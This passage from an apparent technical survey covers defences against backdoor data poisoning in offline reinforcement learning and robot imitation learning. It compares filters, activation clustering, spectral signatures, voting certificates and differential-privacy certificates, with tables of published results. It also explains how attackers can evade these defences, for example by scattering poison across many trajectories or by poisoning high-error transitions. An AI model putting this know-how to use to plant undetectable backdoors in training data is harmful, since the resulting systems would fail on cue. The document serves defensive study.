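Adding three such episodes to 320 clean ones reduced the robot's success rate to 0% when the trigger word was present, while it stayed near 50% without the word. A model trained only on clean data succeeded 27.8% of the time when the word was present, so the poison accounts only for the drop from 27.8% to 0%. Checking for pictures that never change would probably have found all three episodes, but it would miss episodes in which an attacker recorded real movements. Bühler and Schutera call for dataset auditing and anomaly detection but test neither.

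### Filters that researchers have measured

Most recent filters for robot demonstrations look for clumsy work by honest people. Sojib, Arthanat and Begum (2026), in *An Efficient Metric for Data Quality Measurement in Imitation Learning*, describe one that needs no trained model. It takes the path of the robot's hand, splits it into slow and fast oscillations, and adds up their power. If x_d(t) is the hand's position along axis d at step t and X_d(Ω) is the strength of the oscillation at frequency Ω, the score is proportional to

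W = Σ_Ω Σ_d |X_d(Ω)|²

The filter ranks demonstrations by W and discards a chosen fraction with the highest scores. Sojib and colleagues tested it on four sets of 300 simulated demonstrations that people had labelled from 1 (worse) to 3 (better). After it discarded half of each set, the average label of the remaining demonstrations was between 2.47 and 2.67, compared with 1.99 for random deletion and 2.67 for perfect selection. DemInf and CUPID, which need more computation, gave averages between 2.30 and 2.57.

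The score may partly measure a demonstration's length, because by Parseval's theorem the total power over all frequencies is proportional to the sum of the squared positions, and longer demonstrations add more terms to that sum. The filter uses only the hand's position, so it can't detect a trigger in a picture or an instruction. It also probably wouldn't remove Bühler and Schutera's frozen episodes, which contain no jerky movement. Sojib and colleagues explicitly exclude adversarial demonstrations from their work.

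Several other filters need a trained model and also target quality. *Quality over Quantity* (2026) estimates how strongly each recorded action influences a model's predictions on validation data, and removes demonstrations such as failed attempts. *SCIZOR* (2025) filters large robot datasets without human labels. *CUPID* (2025) comes closest to the backdoor problem because, in one real-robot task, it is meant to remove demonstrations with spurious correlations, where an incidental feature happens to go with a particular behaviour. A backdoor trigger creates the same kind of correlation, but an attacker plants it deliberately and may make it rare.

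Researchers have tested a few neural-network-based detectors against deliberate poison in offline reinforcement learning. Gong and colleagues tried activation clustering and a related method on their triggered datasets, and neither identified the poisoned records reliably. In *Collapsing Sequence-Level Data-Policy Coverage via Poisoning Attack in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Zhou, Man and colleagues (2025) made small changes to 5% of the transitions in three robot datasets. They ran GradCon, an anomaly detector that uses the gradients a record produces in a neural network. On average, 7.8% of the records it flagged were poisoned, and it found 24.8% of the poisoned records. The corresponding scores for clean data were 7.6% and 24.7%, so the detector could barely distinguish poisoned data from clean data.

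This result is discouraging for detecting subtle edits, but Zhou and colleagues didn't test a backdoor. Their poison contains no trigger and makes the policy perform badly all the time. They also changed values by no more than about 5%, whereas a trigger has to be distinct enough for the policy to recognise.

Nobody appears to have tested filters of the kind described here, which don't need a network trained on the suspect file, on data that contains a trigger. In *UNIDOOR*, Ma, Zhou and colleagues (2025) wrote that the value of sample filtering against backdoors in online reinforcement learning "remains unexplored". A defence in *Backdoors in Learning-Based Industrial Robotic Arm Manipulation* (2026) cleans suspicious parts of the camera image while the policy runs, rather than filtering the demonstrations. The four checks above should catch the published offline attacks as described, but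 this is an inference from how those attacks edit the records, not an experimental result.

### What deleting rare states costs

A filter that removes unusual states will also remove some of the most valuable clean ones. A recording of a robot regaining its balance may be the only example of how to recover from a stumble. Zhou and colleagues give the example of a car that mostly drives straight, so turns are rare but essential.

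False alarms also matter more when there is little poison. Suppose 1,000 of a million records are poisoned and the check catches 70% of them, with one false alarm per 1,000 clean records. It would flag 700 poisoned records and 999 clean ones. Deleting all the flagged records would discard more clean records than poisoned ones, and the 300 poisoned records left might still be enough to implant the backdoor.

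Researchers measure the risk of missing data with a concentrability coefficient,

C = largest value of d(s, a) / μ(s, a)

where d is how often the policy under study would visit a state and take an action, and μ is how often the dataset contains them. Zhou and colleagues use a known bound in which the possible error in estimated value grows in proportion to C. They extend it to sequences of l steps, where the coefficient can reach C to the power l. If a filter deletes three quarters of the records of a rare manoeuvre, the ratio for each step rises fourfold. If it deletes them independently, only about one in 1,000 five-step sequences survives whole. The bound describes the worst case, so the actual loss may be far smaller.

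Their experiments suggest that the loss can be severe. When they changed the rarest 1% of behaviour patterns in the Walker2D data to resemble common ones, the return of a CQL policy fell from 3,132 to 438. Part of this damage may come from the false records they created, because deleting the rare sequences instead did less harm. They used only one random seed for each environment.

Liu and colleagues tested deletion more directly. They added random noise to some of the states in three robot datasets, then removed exactly those records, as a perfect filter would. Offline algorithms including CQL and IQL did not fully regain their performance, especially when only a tenth of the dataset was available. Methods that learn from whole sequences failed on the incomplete trajectories. Liu and colleagues therefore repair noisy records instead of deleting them, using a generative model trained on the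 suspect dataset. They tested it on random and adversarial noise, so it may not restore a record that contains a trigger and a plausible harmful action.

Removing rare data can also help. Chen, Lessing and colleagues (*Curating Demonstrations using Online Experience*, 2025) raised robots' success rates by 15 to 35 percentage points by filtering out unreliable strategies, some of them underrepresented in the data. But they judged strategies by running a policy and observing which ones failed, not by how rare they were. A developer who can't test a policy this way should have a person inspect flagged records before deleting them. Some training methods keep suspicious records but give them less weight, which preserves part of their value.

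### Hashes and provenance

Unlike the checks above, a published hash can reveal any change, however subtle, made after the dataset's release. But the hash should reach the developer by a separate route or carry the publisher's digital signature, because someone who can replace a file on a download page can often replace the hash beside it.

If contributors also sign each trajectory when they record it, the developer can detect changes made between collection and release. But a dishonest contributor can sign poisoned records, and an honest one may sign a recording in which someone else placed a trigger in front of the camera.

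Provenance is a record of who collected each trajectory, with what machine and policy, and what anyone changed afterward. It makes the other checks more useful, though it can't prove that a contributor is honest. If one contributor supplied 1% of the records but 40% of the flagged ones, the developer knows whose data to investigate, whereas an average over the whole file might hide the problem. The developer can also exclude all of that contributor's records without deleting rare states from everyone else's.

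Screening matters most for pooled datasets. Bühler and Schutera cite a community robotics collection with 481 datasets and 22,900 episodes. To reach the poisoning rate of about 1% that disabled their robot, an attacker would have to contribute about 230 episodes, though Bühler and Schutera caution that nobody knows whether the attack works at that scale. An attacker could spread those episodes over several accounts, so comparing contributors might not reveal them.

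The most trustworthy data is what the developer records on their own machine. A few thousand transitions may be too few to train a good policy but enough to estimate the normal correlations and prediction errors that the other checks need. These transitions should cover the same range of situations as the downloaded file, or the checks will flag clean records because the developer's own data contains nothing similar.

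## Finding poisoned records from a trained network's activations

A poisoned record can look ordinary in the file but still produce unusual activations in a network. A backdoored policy acts differently when the trigger is present, so some of its activations must respond to the trigger. A developer can therefore train a policy on the suspect file without deploying it, run the file's records through the policy, and look for a group of records with unusual activations. The same method can monitor a policy after deployment, but finding the poisoned records earlier lets the developer delete them and retrain first.

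Activation clustering and spectral signatures both use a trained network's activations to find poisoned records. Researchers developed them for classifiers, mainly of images. On offline-trained policies, the two methods have found almost all the poison in a few cases but performed about as well as chance in many others.

### Activation clustering

*Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Activation Clustering* (2018) introduced the first method for finding poisoned records from a trained network's activations. Suppose an attacker puts a sticker on pictures of stop signs and labels them "speed limit". A network trained on these pictures gives them the same label as real speed limit signs, but it recognises the real signs by their own features and the poisoned pictures by the features of a stop sign together with the sticker. The method looks for this difference in the activations.

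1. Train a network on the suspect data.
2. Feed in all the records that have the same label, and save the activations of the last hidden layer, just before the output.
3. Reduce each record's activations to a few numbers. Principal component analysis does this by keeping the directions along which the activations vary most.
4. Divide the records into two clusters with k-means. This algorithm assigns each record to the nearer of two centres, moves each centre to the average of its records, and repeats until the clusters stop changing.
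5. Decide whether either cluster is poisoned, for example because it is unusually small.

Step 3 is necessary because clustering works poorly on points with many dimensions. For step 4, the inventors also tried three other clustering algorithms, but k-means gave the best combination of speed and accuracy. *Stealthy Backdoor Attack for Code Models* (2023) describes the same procedure for models that process computer programs.

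The last step is the hardest because, as *An Overview of Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks and Possible Defences* (2021) points out, k-means produces two clusters whether or not the data contains poison. One option is to compute the silhouette score, which measures how well the clusters are separated, and to suspect poison when it is high. But in image classification experiments, *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models* (2022) found that many sets of clean images scored as high as sets that included triggered ones. Clean data can therefore form well-separated clusters, but the experiments don't show how often the method misses deliberate poison, because their triggers exploited weaknesses in normally trained networks.

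Gong and colleagues used cluster size instead. They reduced each input's activations to three numbers, ran k-means with two clusters, and flagged a cluster if it held less than 35% of the inputs.

### Spectral signatures

Tran, Li and Madry introduced spectral signatures in 2018, also for image classifiers. Their method gives each record a score instead of assigning it to a cluster. Let h_i be the activations for record i and μ the average over all records with the same label. The developer subtracts μ from every h_i and finds v, the direction along which the results vary most, known as the top singular direction. The score is

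τ_i = [(h_i − μ) · v]²

The developer then removes the records with the highest scores and trains a new network on the rest.

Suppose that 10% of the records are poisoned and that their activations centre on a point at distance D from the centre of the clean ones. The overall average is then 0.1D from the clean centre and 0.9D from the poisoned one. If v points from one centre to the other, a record at the clean centre scores 0.01D² and a record at the poisoned centre scores 0.81D², 81 times as much.

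The developer has to decide how many records to remove. Gong and colleagues let the method remove up to 1.2 times the true number of poisoned records, but a real developer wouldn't know the true number. At a poisoning rate of 10%, that limit is 12% of the file. A developer who applied the same limit to a clean file would delete up to 12% of the good data.

### Results on offline-trained policies

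Gong and colleagues tested both methods on policies trained with nine algorithms on each of their four poisoned datasets. Among these algorithms, AWAC imitates recorded actions more strongly the better they seem, PLAS-P chooses actions from a compressed representation of the recorded ones, and TD3+BC adds behaviour cloning (BC) to a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. SAC-off is the offline version of soft actor-critic.

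Precision is the share of flagged inputs that are poisoned, and recall is the share of poisoned inputs that the method flags. The first table gives activation clustering's precision and recall, in that order, as percentages averaged over five repetitions.

| Algorithm | Hopper | Half-Cheetah | Walker2D | Carla-Lane |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AWAC | 9.0, 10.0 | 0, 0 | 0.1, 0.2 | 0, 0 |
| BC | 8.2, 5.6 | 5.8, 10.5 | 10.0, 78.9 | 52.3, 100 |
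| BCQ | 4.4, 1.5 | 10.8, 3.5 | 9.3, 52.4 | 0, 0 |
| BEAR | 14.7, 20.1 | 10.0, 49.8 | 9.0, 7.3 | 0, 0 |
| CQL | 18.6, 25.1 | 0, 0 | 98.7, 70.0 | 100, 100 |
| IQL | 17.0, 33.4 | 10.0, 24.0 | 36.0, 100 | 89.3, 100 |
| PLAS-P | 17.6, 31.0 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 7.7, 34.0 |
| SAC-off | 18.8, 28.6 | 10.0, 24.9 | 0, 0 | 8.1, 9.4 |
| TD3+BC | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 5.5, 14.7 | 92.0, 91.4 |
| Published average | 10.4, 17.3 | 5.1, 12.5 | 18.7, 35.9 | 39.4, 49.5 |

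The second table gives the same measures for spectral signatures.

| Algorithm | Hopper | Half-Cheetah | Walker2D | Carla-Lane |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AWAC | 4.4, 5.4 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |
| BC | 0, 0 | 26.0, 30.2 | 13.9, 16.3 | 66.7, 76.8 |
| BCQ | 0.9, 0.9 | 0, 0 | 39.0, 45.7 | 0, 0 |
| BEAR | 0, 0 | 12.7, 14.9 | 5.0, 9.9 | 4.3, 5.1 |
| CQL | 19.4, 21.9 | 0, 0 | 24.5, 62.0 | 31.1, 35.0 |
| IQL | 13.3, 15.9 | 7.1, 8.3 | 63.4, 73.9 | 0, 0 |
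| PLAS-P | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 9.6, 50.2 | 0, 0 |
| SAC-off | 31.1, 35.0 | 9.4, 12.3 | 0, 0 | 50.7, 59.3 |
| TD3+BC | 14.1, 16.7 | 7.1, 8.3 | 8.3, 7.4 | 23.9, 61.0 |
| Published average | 9.3, 10.6 | 6.9, 7.1 | 19.0, 30.5 | 23.1, 26.7 |

Results varied widely around these averages, depending on the algorithm. On Carla-Lane, activation clustering found at least 91% of the poisoned inputs for four algorithms and at most 34% for the other five. Its F1 score, which combines precision P and recall R as 2PR/(P + R), was 1.0 for CQL and 0.94 for IQL. Spectral signatures found no poisoned inputs for IQL on the same task.

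A developer can use this variation, because the policy used for screening doesn't have to be the one they deploy. They could train several algorithms on the same file and inspect the records flagged using each one. With CQL on Carla-Lane, they would see the same white patch in every flagged image. This approach would have helped much less on Half-Cheetah and Hopper, where the best F1 scores across all algorithms and both methods were 0.29 and 0.33.

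Some of the published averages don't match the values they summarise. The nine precision figures for activation clustering on Hopper average 12.0% (published as 10.4%), and those for spectral signatures on Carla-Lane average 19.6% (published as 23.1%). These differences don't change the overall findings.

The F1 scores in the paper's introduction, 0.12, 0.07, 0.21 and 0.34 for the four tasks, are averages of activation clustering and spectral signatures. On Carla-Lane, activation clustering scored 0.42 and spectral signatures 0.25, which average about 0.34. An earlier version of the paper, *Mind Your Data! Hiding Backdoors in Offline Reinforcement Learning Datasets* (Gong, Yang and colleagues, 2022), reported scores of 0.12, 0.07, 0.31 and 0.42 for activation clustering alone, on four algorithms.

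### Whether the methods did better than chance

If a fraction q of the inputs is poisoned, flagging inputs at random gives, on average, a precision of q and a recall equal to the share of inputs flagged. Gong and colleagues don't state what share of their test inputs was poisoned. If it was 10%, as in the training data, activation clustering did about as well as chance on Hopper and worse than chance on Half-Cheetah.

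Several individual results fit this reading closely. For IQL on Half-Cheetah, precision was 10.0% and recall was 24.0%. With q at 10%, the flagged cluster would have contained 24% of all inputs and 24% of the poisoned ones, as if the clusters were unrelated to the trigger. Precision was also 10.0% for BEAR and SAC-off on Half-Cheetah and for behaviour cloning on Walker2D.

However, other details contradict it. The share of inputs flagged is

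q × recall / precision

For behaviour cloning on Walker2D, this is 79% if q is 10%, but the method should flag only clusters below 35%, which would require q to be below 4.4%. If q was that low on every task, the average precision on Hopper was almost three times chance, though still too low for a useful filter.

The spectral results have a similar problem. Recall divided by precision gives the ratio of flagged inputs to poisoned ones. This ratio should never exceed 1.2, but it is clearly higher in five cases and reaches 5.2 for PLAS-P on Walker2D. The settings may have varied between experiments, or the procedure may have differed from the description. Testing policies trained on clean data would help show how often the methods raise false alarms, but Gong and colleagues report results only for poisoned policies.

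### Why robot data is harder than labelled images

In image classification, the developer clusters the records for each label separately. All the pictures with one label should show the same kind of object, so two distinct patterns of activation among them are suspicious. A robot's actions are continuous and have no such labels. Gong and colleagues do not mention grouping records by action, so the inputs in a cluster could come from any part of the robot's movement.

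The developer could group the records by dividing the actions into ranges, but even three ranges for each of Half-Cheetah's six torques would give 3⁶ = 729 groups. The harmful action also varies from state to state, because it imitates what a weak policy would do, so the poisoned records would probably be spread over many groups. The lack of a fixed harmful action also makes it harder to use Neural Cleanse, a method that tries to reconstruct the trigger.

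When the developer clusters all the records together, the movement itself may dominate the result. A running robot's activations are likely to differ between moments when a foot is on the ground and moments when it is in the air. If two groups make up shares w and 1 − w of the data and their centres are a distance D apart, the difference between them adds

w(1 − w)D²

to the total variance. For two equal phases of movement this is 0.25D². For a poisoned group that makes up 10% of the data it is only 0.09D². The poisoned group would have to lie about 1.7 times as far from the clean records as the two phases lie from each other to contribute equally. At a poisoning rate of 5%, it would have to lie 2.3 times as far.

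Both methods look for the largest differences, so either can find the phases instead of the trigger. If k-means splits the movement into roughly equal halves, neither cluster falls below 35% and the developer flags nothing. This could account for some of the zeros in the first table. If the split is uneven, the developer flags the shorter phase, which contains about the same proportion of poison as the longer one. Gong and colleagues didn't examine what the records in each cluster had in common, so this explanation is plausible but untested.

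The trigger may also change the activations too little to stand out. In the three robot tasks, its median values make a triggered state resemble many normal ones. A standard policy network computes the action directly from its last hidden layer, so the trigger must change that layer's activations enough to change the action. But this change may be small compared with those that occur during every stride.

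A harmful backdoor can be hard to detect from a network's activations. The behaviour cloning policy on Hopper lost 86.4% of its return when the trigger lasted 20 steps, yet activation clustering found only 5.6% of the poisoned inputs. With IQL on Carla-Lane, the method found every poisoned input even though the trigger reduced the return by only 9.1%. Detection seems to depend more on how visible the trigger is than on how much damage it does.

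The Carla-Lane trigger is a white 4-by-4-pixel patch in the corner of a 48-by-48-pixel image. It covers only 0.7% of the image, but it looks the same in every poisoned record and, as Gong and colleagues note, differs greatly from the pixels around it. A few units in the network can learn to activate only for such a pattern, which would produce a compact group of unusual activations. Smaller patterns are harder to find, even in images. According to the 2021 overview, the activations of poisoned and clean images don't separate well with a single-pixel trigger on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs.

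Comparing each record with those whose activations are most similar might suit robot data better. The overview also describes a defence for image datasets, based on deep k-nearest neighbours, that checks whether a record's label agrees with those of its neighbours. A developer could compare actions in the same way. If the trigger barely changes the activations, a poisoned record's neighbours will mostly be clean, and its harmful action will differ from theirs. If the trigger changes the activations a lot, the neighbours will be other poisoned records and the check will fail, but clustering should then work. Neither Gong and colleagues nor Zhao and colleagues tried this check.

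### How much of the poison a filter has to remove

A filter with recall R and precision P changes the poisoning rate from q to

q(1 − R) / (1 − qR/P)

The table applies this formula to some of the activation clustering results. It assumes that 10% of the test inputs were poisoned and that the filter would work equally well on the training file.

| Task and algorithm | Precision, recall | Clean records deleted | Poisoning rate afterward |
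|---|---|---|---|
| Half-Cheetah, IQL | 10.0%, 24.0% | 24% | 10% |
| Hopper, CQL | 18.6%, 25.1% | 12% | 8.7% |
| Walker2D, CQL | 98.7%, 70.0% | 0.1% | 3.2% |
| Walker2D, IQL | 36.0%, 100% | 20% | 0% |
| Carla-Lane, BC | 52.3%, 100% | 10% | 0% |
| Carla-Lane, CQL | 100%, 100% | 0% | 0% |

In the first row, the developer deletes almost a quarter of the good data and gets no benefit. The CQL result on Walker2D is much better, but a poisoning rate of 3.2% may still be enough to implant a backdoor.

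Nobody has established a safe poisoning rate for offline reinforcement learning. Gong and colleagues tested rates of 10% and above, and Zhao and colleagues tested none below 5%. Bühler and Schutera disabled a robot arm trained by imitation learning with only about 1% of its episodes poisoned. To reduce a poisoning rate from 10% to 1%, a filter needs a recall of at least 91%, even if it deletes no clean records. Activation clustering reached that recall in five of its 36 tests, and spectral signatures in none.

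Which poisoned records remain can matter as much as how many. Zhao and colleagues measured this by choosing which transitions to poison according to their temporal-difference error,

| r + γ · max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a) |

where the maximum is over the next action a′. The error shows how much a record disagrees with the current estimates of value. Records with large errors cause large changes during training, so an attacker can use them to influence the policy more.

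With 5% of the Walker2D data poisoned at random, a CQL policy had a clean return of 3,485 and a triggered return of 2,972 when the trigger appeared at every tenth step. When Zhao and colleagues instead poisoned the 5% of transitions with the largest errors, the clean return was almost the same, 3,430, but the triggered return fell to 452. On Hopper, the triggered return was 1,031 with random poisoning and 33 when the transitions with the largest errors were poisoned.

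The advantage of influential poison over random poison depends on how the trigger appears. When the trigger appeared at every twentieth step on Walker2D, the policy's return was 3,290 with random poison and 3,166 with influential poison. When the trigger lasted 20 consecutive steps, the returns were 1,803 and 1,791, so random poison was about as harmful, reducing the policy's return by almost half.

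In another experiment, Zhao and colleagues approximated a filter that removes half the poison. They first poisoned the 10% of transitions with the largest errors, then only the top 5%, and then only the next 5%. The table gives the returns of CQL policies in clean runs and in runs with the trigger at every tenth step.

| Task | Whole top 10% poisoned | Only the top 5% | Only the next 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
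| Walker2D | 2,382, then 213 | 3,430, then 452 | 3,087, then 1,580 |
| Half-Cheetah | 4,696, then 3,106 | 4,726, then 2,873 | 4,712, then 3,345 |
| Hopper | 937, then 34 | 1,941, then 33 | 1,820, then 47 |

On Walker2D, removing half of the poisoned records helped considerably if it was the more influential half, and much less if it was the other half. On Hopper, removing half barely changed the triggered return but brought the clean return back to about normal. A partly successful filter could therefore remove the visible signs of poisoning while leaving the backdoor in place.

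These results come from one algorithm, and Zhao and colleagues don't report how much the results varied between training runs. They also replaced the poisoned transitions with the originals, but a developer filtering a dataset would have to train without the originals. Running the filter again may not find the rest of the poison, because a smaller poisoned group adds less variance and is harder to separate from ordinary movement.

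## Training methods that limit the influence of poisoned data

A filter helps only if it finds most of the poisoned records. Some training methods instead limit how much any small group of records can change the policy, without looking for the poisoned ones.

Two of these methods come with a certificate, which is a proof that the policy's action or return stays within stated limits if the attacker changed no more than a stated number of records. Except where noted, the experiments below used offline reinforcement learning in simulators and video games.

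### Voting among separately trained policies

The three-step method in *COPA* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2022) produced the first certificates for offline reinforcement learning that a developer can compute in practice.

1. Assign each trajectory to one partition of the dataset, using only the trajectory's own content. For Atari video games, they added up all the pixel values in the trajectory, divided by the number of partitions and used the remainder as the partition's number.
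2. Train a separate policy, called a subpolicy, on each partition.
3. At every step, let the subpolicies vote and take the action with the most votes.

The proof depends on the first step, which assigns each trajectory to a partition by its content. Adding or removing a trajectory therefore changes only one partition, and so only one subpolicy. Altering a trajectory can change two, because the new version may belong in a different partition. If assignment depended on a trajectory's position in the file, an attacker could insert one trajectory and push all the later ones into different partitions.

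Each changed subpolicy can take one vote from the leading action and give it to the runner-up, which reduces the lead by two. If the leading action has n₁ votes and the runner-up n₂, the vote tolerates

K = (n₁ − n₂) / 2, rounded down

added or removed trajectories. If the runner-up would win a tie, the developer first subtracts one from the lead.

For example, suppose 50 subpolicies control a car, and 34 vote to brake, 10 to accelerate and 6 for other actions. An attacker who changes 12 votes from braking to accelerating produces a tie at 22. The vote therefore tolerates 12 added or removed trajectories, or 11 if accelerating wins ties. It tolerates about half as many altered trajectories, because each one counts as a removal and an addition.

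The developer can calculate this from the suspect file without a clean copy. If the attacker made at most K changes, the clean file is within K changes of the suspect one, so policies trained on the clean file would have chosen the same action.

### Combining votes from several steps

The vote is often close in the states where a mistake does the most harm. Wu and colleagues call these bottleneck states and give the example of the ball approaching the paddle in Pong. They tested three voting rules, two of which use votes from earlier steps to widen the lead.

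- PARL (per-state partition aggregation) counts only the votes for the current state.
- TPARL (temporal partition aggregation) adds up the votes from a fixed number of recent steps.
- DPARL (dynamic temporal partition aggregation) chooses how many recent steps to include, up to a limit, so that the average lead per step is as large as possible.

In one example, six subpolicies choose between two actions. The current vote is 3 to 3, so under PARL an attacker can change the result by changing one subpolicy. TPARL counts votes over the last seven steps, where the first action leads 36 to 6. Changing a subpolicy that always voted for the first action reduces this lead of 30 by 14, so TPARL tolerates two changes. DPARL tolerates only one, because an attacker who changes two subpolicies can make it count only the current step, where the second action is now ahead.

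Counting older votes can make the policy slow to react. The table shows clean returns with 50 subpolicies. Wu and colleagues trained these with DQN, a standard algorithm for choosing among a few discrete actions. Freeway and Breakout are Atari games, and Highway is a driving simulator.

| Rule | Freeway | Breakout | Highway |
|---|---|---|---|
| PARL | 10.95 | 60.25 | 29.05 |
| TPARL, 4 steps | 11.65 | 14.95 | 13.43 |
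| DPARL, up to 5 steps | 11.90 | 45.00 | 22.51 |

In Freeway, the best action usually stays the same from one step to the next, and both rules that use earlier votes also gave stronger certificates. In Breakout and Highway, the best action changes more often, and PARL often had the stronger certificates. TPARL lost three quarters of the return in Breakout.

### What the two certificates cover

The calculation for braking and accelerating certifies a single action. It works in any state, including one that contains a trigger, but the developer has to recount the votes in each new state. If the vote in a triggered state is still 34 to 10, an attacker who altered six trajectories cannot have caused the result.

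Wu and colleagues also certify the cumulative reward, the return of a whole episode. They start with the episode that the policy would play if nobody had tampered with the data. They then increase the number of allowed changes until another action could win one of the votes, follow that action in the simulator, and repeat this for the states it leads to. The lowest return on any branch is the certified minimum.

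This search needs a simulator in which the same action always has the same result. The number of branches also grows very quickly, so Wu and colleagues limited the search to 400 steps of Freeway and 75 of Breakout. More importantly for backdoors, the search covers only states that occur without tampering. It therefore gives a lower bound on the clean return but not on the triggered return.

### Why scattered poison defeats the vote

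Even a unanimous vote of 50 subpolicies tolerates at most 25 added or removed trajectories, or 12 altered ones. An attacker can exceed this limit with very little poison by altering single transitions in different trajectories.

Gong and colleagues' medium Half-Cheetah dataset has a million transitions, divided into about 1,000 trajectories of 1,000 steps each. If an attacker alters a fraction p of the transitions at random, the probability that a given trajectory contains no altered transitions is (1 − p)^1000. At the 10% poisoning rate they used, this is 0.9^1000, or about 2 × 10⁻⁴⁶.

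| Transitions altered | Share of the file | Trajectories affected, out of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.001% | about 10 |
| 100 | 0.01% | about 95 |
| 1,000 | 0.1% | about 632 |
| 10,000 | 1% | practically all |
| 100,000 | 10% | all |

At a 10% poisoning rate, every partition contains poison, so the certificate guarantees nothing. Assigning individual transitions to partitions wouldn't help, because the vote would then tolerate only about 12 altered transitions.

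Gong and colleagues describe their sampling inconsistently. Their algorithm draws single transitions, each with a state, an action and a reward, but their published reply to reviewers refers to randomly sampled episodes. The algorithm is more specific, so they probably altered scattered transitions. The difference matters little for this defence, because poisoning 10% of the episodes would still alter about 100 trajectories, far more than 12. If those were spread at random, they would reach about 43 of the 50 partitions.

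The vote could still work without a guarantee, but most of the subpolicies would probably learn the same backdoor, because each would train on about 20,000 transitions, 2,000 of them poisoned.

Voting is better suited to defending against an attacker who adds a few whole episodes. The three episodes that Bühler and Schutera added to their imitation learning dataset could change at most three subpolicies, so a lead of seven votes would certify an action. But splitting that dataset into 50 partitions would leave only about six episodes in each, probably too few to learn the task. The method also needs a short list of actions for the subpolicies to vote on, and their robot arm's movements are continuous.

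### Certificates from differential privacy

*Multi-level Certified Defense Against Poisoning Attacks in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses random noise instead of partitions, which allows its certificate for returns to cover continuous actions and environments with random outcomes. It relies on differential privacy, a technique designed to stop a trained model from revealing the records it learned from. Differential privacy limits each record's influence on the model, which also limits the influence of an attacker who changes a few records.

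To limit the effect of each transition, the developer repeats these steps throughout training:

1. Draw a random batch of transitions.
2. Calculate how each transition would change the network's weights, and shrink any change that exceeds a fixed size.
3. Combine the changes, add random noise and update the weights.

A second version calculates one update for each whole trajectory, shrinks any update that is too large, and adds noise to the average.

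The noise makes the trained policy random, and differential privacy limits how much the data can affect the probability of each outcome. If D and D′ are datasets that differ by the allowed number of changes, M is the training method and S is any set of possible policies, then

Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + β

where ε and β are small if the guarantee is strong. For returns between 0 and R_max, this leads to a bound on the average return,

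J_poisoned ≥ e^(−ε) · (J_clean − β · R_max)

where J_clean and J_poisoned are the average returns of policies trained on clean and poisoned data. In the simplest case, β is zero and ε grows in proportion to the number of changes. If one changed trajectory can reduce the average return by 1%, then 69 can reduce it by half, because e^(−0.69) is about 0.5. In practice, the researchers mostly used a related measure, Rényi differential privacy, which gives tighter bounds over many training steps.

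Each experiment used 50 policies, trained with different random noise, and ten episodes per policy to estimate the average return. The bound applies to the average over all the policies the noise could produce, so a developer who deploys just one could get a policy that performs worse than the bound.

The method can also certify single actions. The developer uses the votes of the 50 policies to estimate how likely training is to produce a policy that prefers each action. They then find the largest number of changes to the training data that could not put another action ahead. The table gives this number averaged over the steps of a game, with DQN as the training algorithm. The COPA rows use PARL with 50 subpolicies.

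| Game and training | Clean return | Changed transitions tolerated | Changed trajectories tolerated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Freeway, no protection | 20.1 | none | none |
| Freeway, noise 1 | 16.9 | 128.1 | 32.6 |
| Freeway, noise 3 | 16.0 | 160.0 | 102.4 |
| Freeway, COPA | 16.4 | not available | 10.1 |
| Breakout, no protection | 385.4 | none | none |
| Breakout, noise 1 | 366.6 | 3.4 | 3.2 |
| Breakout, noise 1.5 | 320.8 | 7.9 | 7.6 |
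| Breakout, noise 2 | 268.4 | 17.7 | 16.9 |
| Breakout, COPA | 325.7 | not available | 6.6 |

In Freeway, the new method tolerated about ten times as many changed trajectories as COPA at a similar clean return. In Breakout, its average advantage was small, at 7.6 changed trajectories compared with 6.6 for COPA. The comparison may understate the difference, because COPA's definition counts an altered trajectory as two changes, while the newer definition counts it as one.

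Protection substantially reduces returns. The strongest noise in the table lowered the return by 20% in Freeway and 30% in Breakout. With C51, an algorithm that estimates a distribution of returns instead of an average, the return in Breakout fell from 389.3 to 102.7. The loss was smaller in Half-Cheetah with IQL, where the return fell 14%, from 96.5 without noise to 83.4 with the strongest noise.

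The certificates for returns look stronger than those for single actions. In Freeway, the method guaranteed at least half the return with 7.17% of the trajectories poisoned, or about 70 of 976. The researchers compare this with 0.008% for COPA, but that would be less than a tenth of one trajectory in this dataset, so the figure must refer to a different dataset or contain an error.

In principle, the bound on returns also covers backdoors. Its proof works for any fixed way of scoring a policy, including the return when a particular trigger is present. A policy trained on slightly poisoned data must therefore perform almost as well with the trigger present as one trained on clean data. This holds even if the developer doesn't know the trigger, although they then can't calculate the guaranteed return.

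Whether Gong and colleagues poisoned episodes or transitions matters for this defence. In Half-Cheetah, with medium noise and 200 of 2,000 trajectories poisoned, the certified minimum return was 48.8, compared with a clean return of 87.0. If an attacker poisoned 10% of the episodes, the policy would therefore be guaranteed about half its normal return, assuming that the trigger barely affects a policy trained on clean data.

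If the attacker scattered the poison across every trajectory, the trajectory guarantee would be useless. The transition guarantee wouldn't help much either. For the same certified return, it covered about ten times as many altered transitions as the trajectory guarantee covered altered trajectories. By that ratio, the certified minimum return of 48.8 would hold for about 2,000 altered transitions, but 10% of the two million transitions is 200,000.

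### Learning from corrupted data

A certificate has to allow for the worst possible attack, so the actual damage may be much smaller than the certified bound. Other methods, known as corruption-robust offline learning, aim to learn well from data that contains errors but don't provide this guarantee. They use three main techniques.

Robust value losses limit the effect of large errors. An algorithm normally fits Q(s, a) by minimising the square of its error, e, so a record with an error 100 times as large pulls 100 times as hard on the estimate. The Huber loss is

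e² / 2 if |e| ≤ k, and k · |e| − k² / 2 otherwise

which limits every record's pull to k. If somebody enters a reward of 500 instead of 5, the record has little more influence than one with a small error.

Uncertainty weighting trains several value networks and gives less weight to records on which their estimates differ. Data recovery tries to reconstruct the original record, as Liu and colleagues did with the generative model described earlier.

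All three techniques work best when the corrupted records conflict with clean ones. If an attacker changes the rewards of 10% of ordinary records at random, clean records outnumber corrupted ones by nine to one in most kinds of state. In triggered states, however, almost all records are poisoned, and they consistently pair the harmful action with a good reward. The value networks would then have small errors and similar estimates, and a generative model could learn the trigger as normal data. The false reward in Gong and colleagues' attack isn't extreme either. These techniques would therefore probably miss the backdoor.

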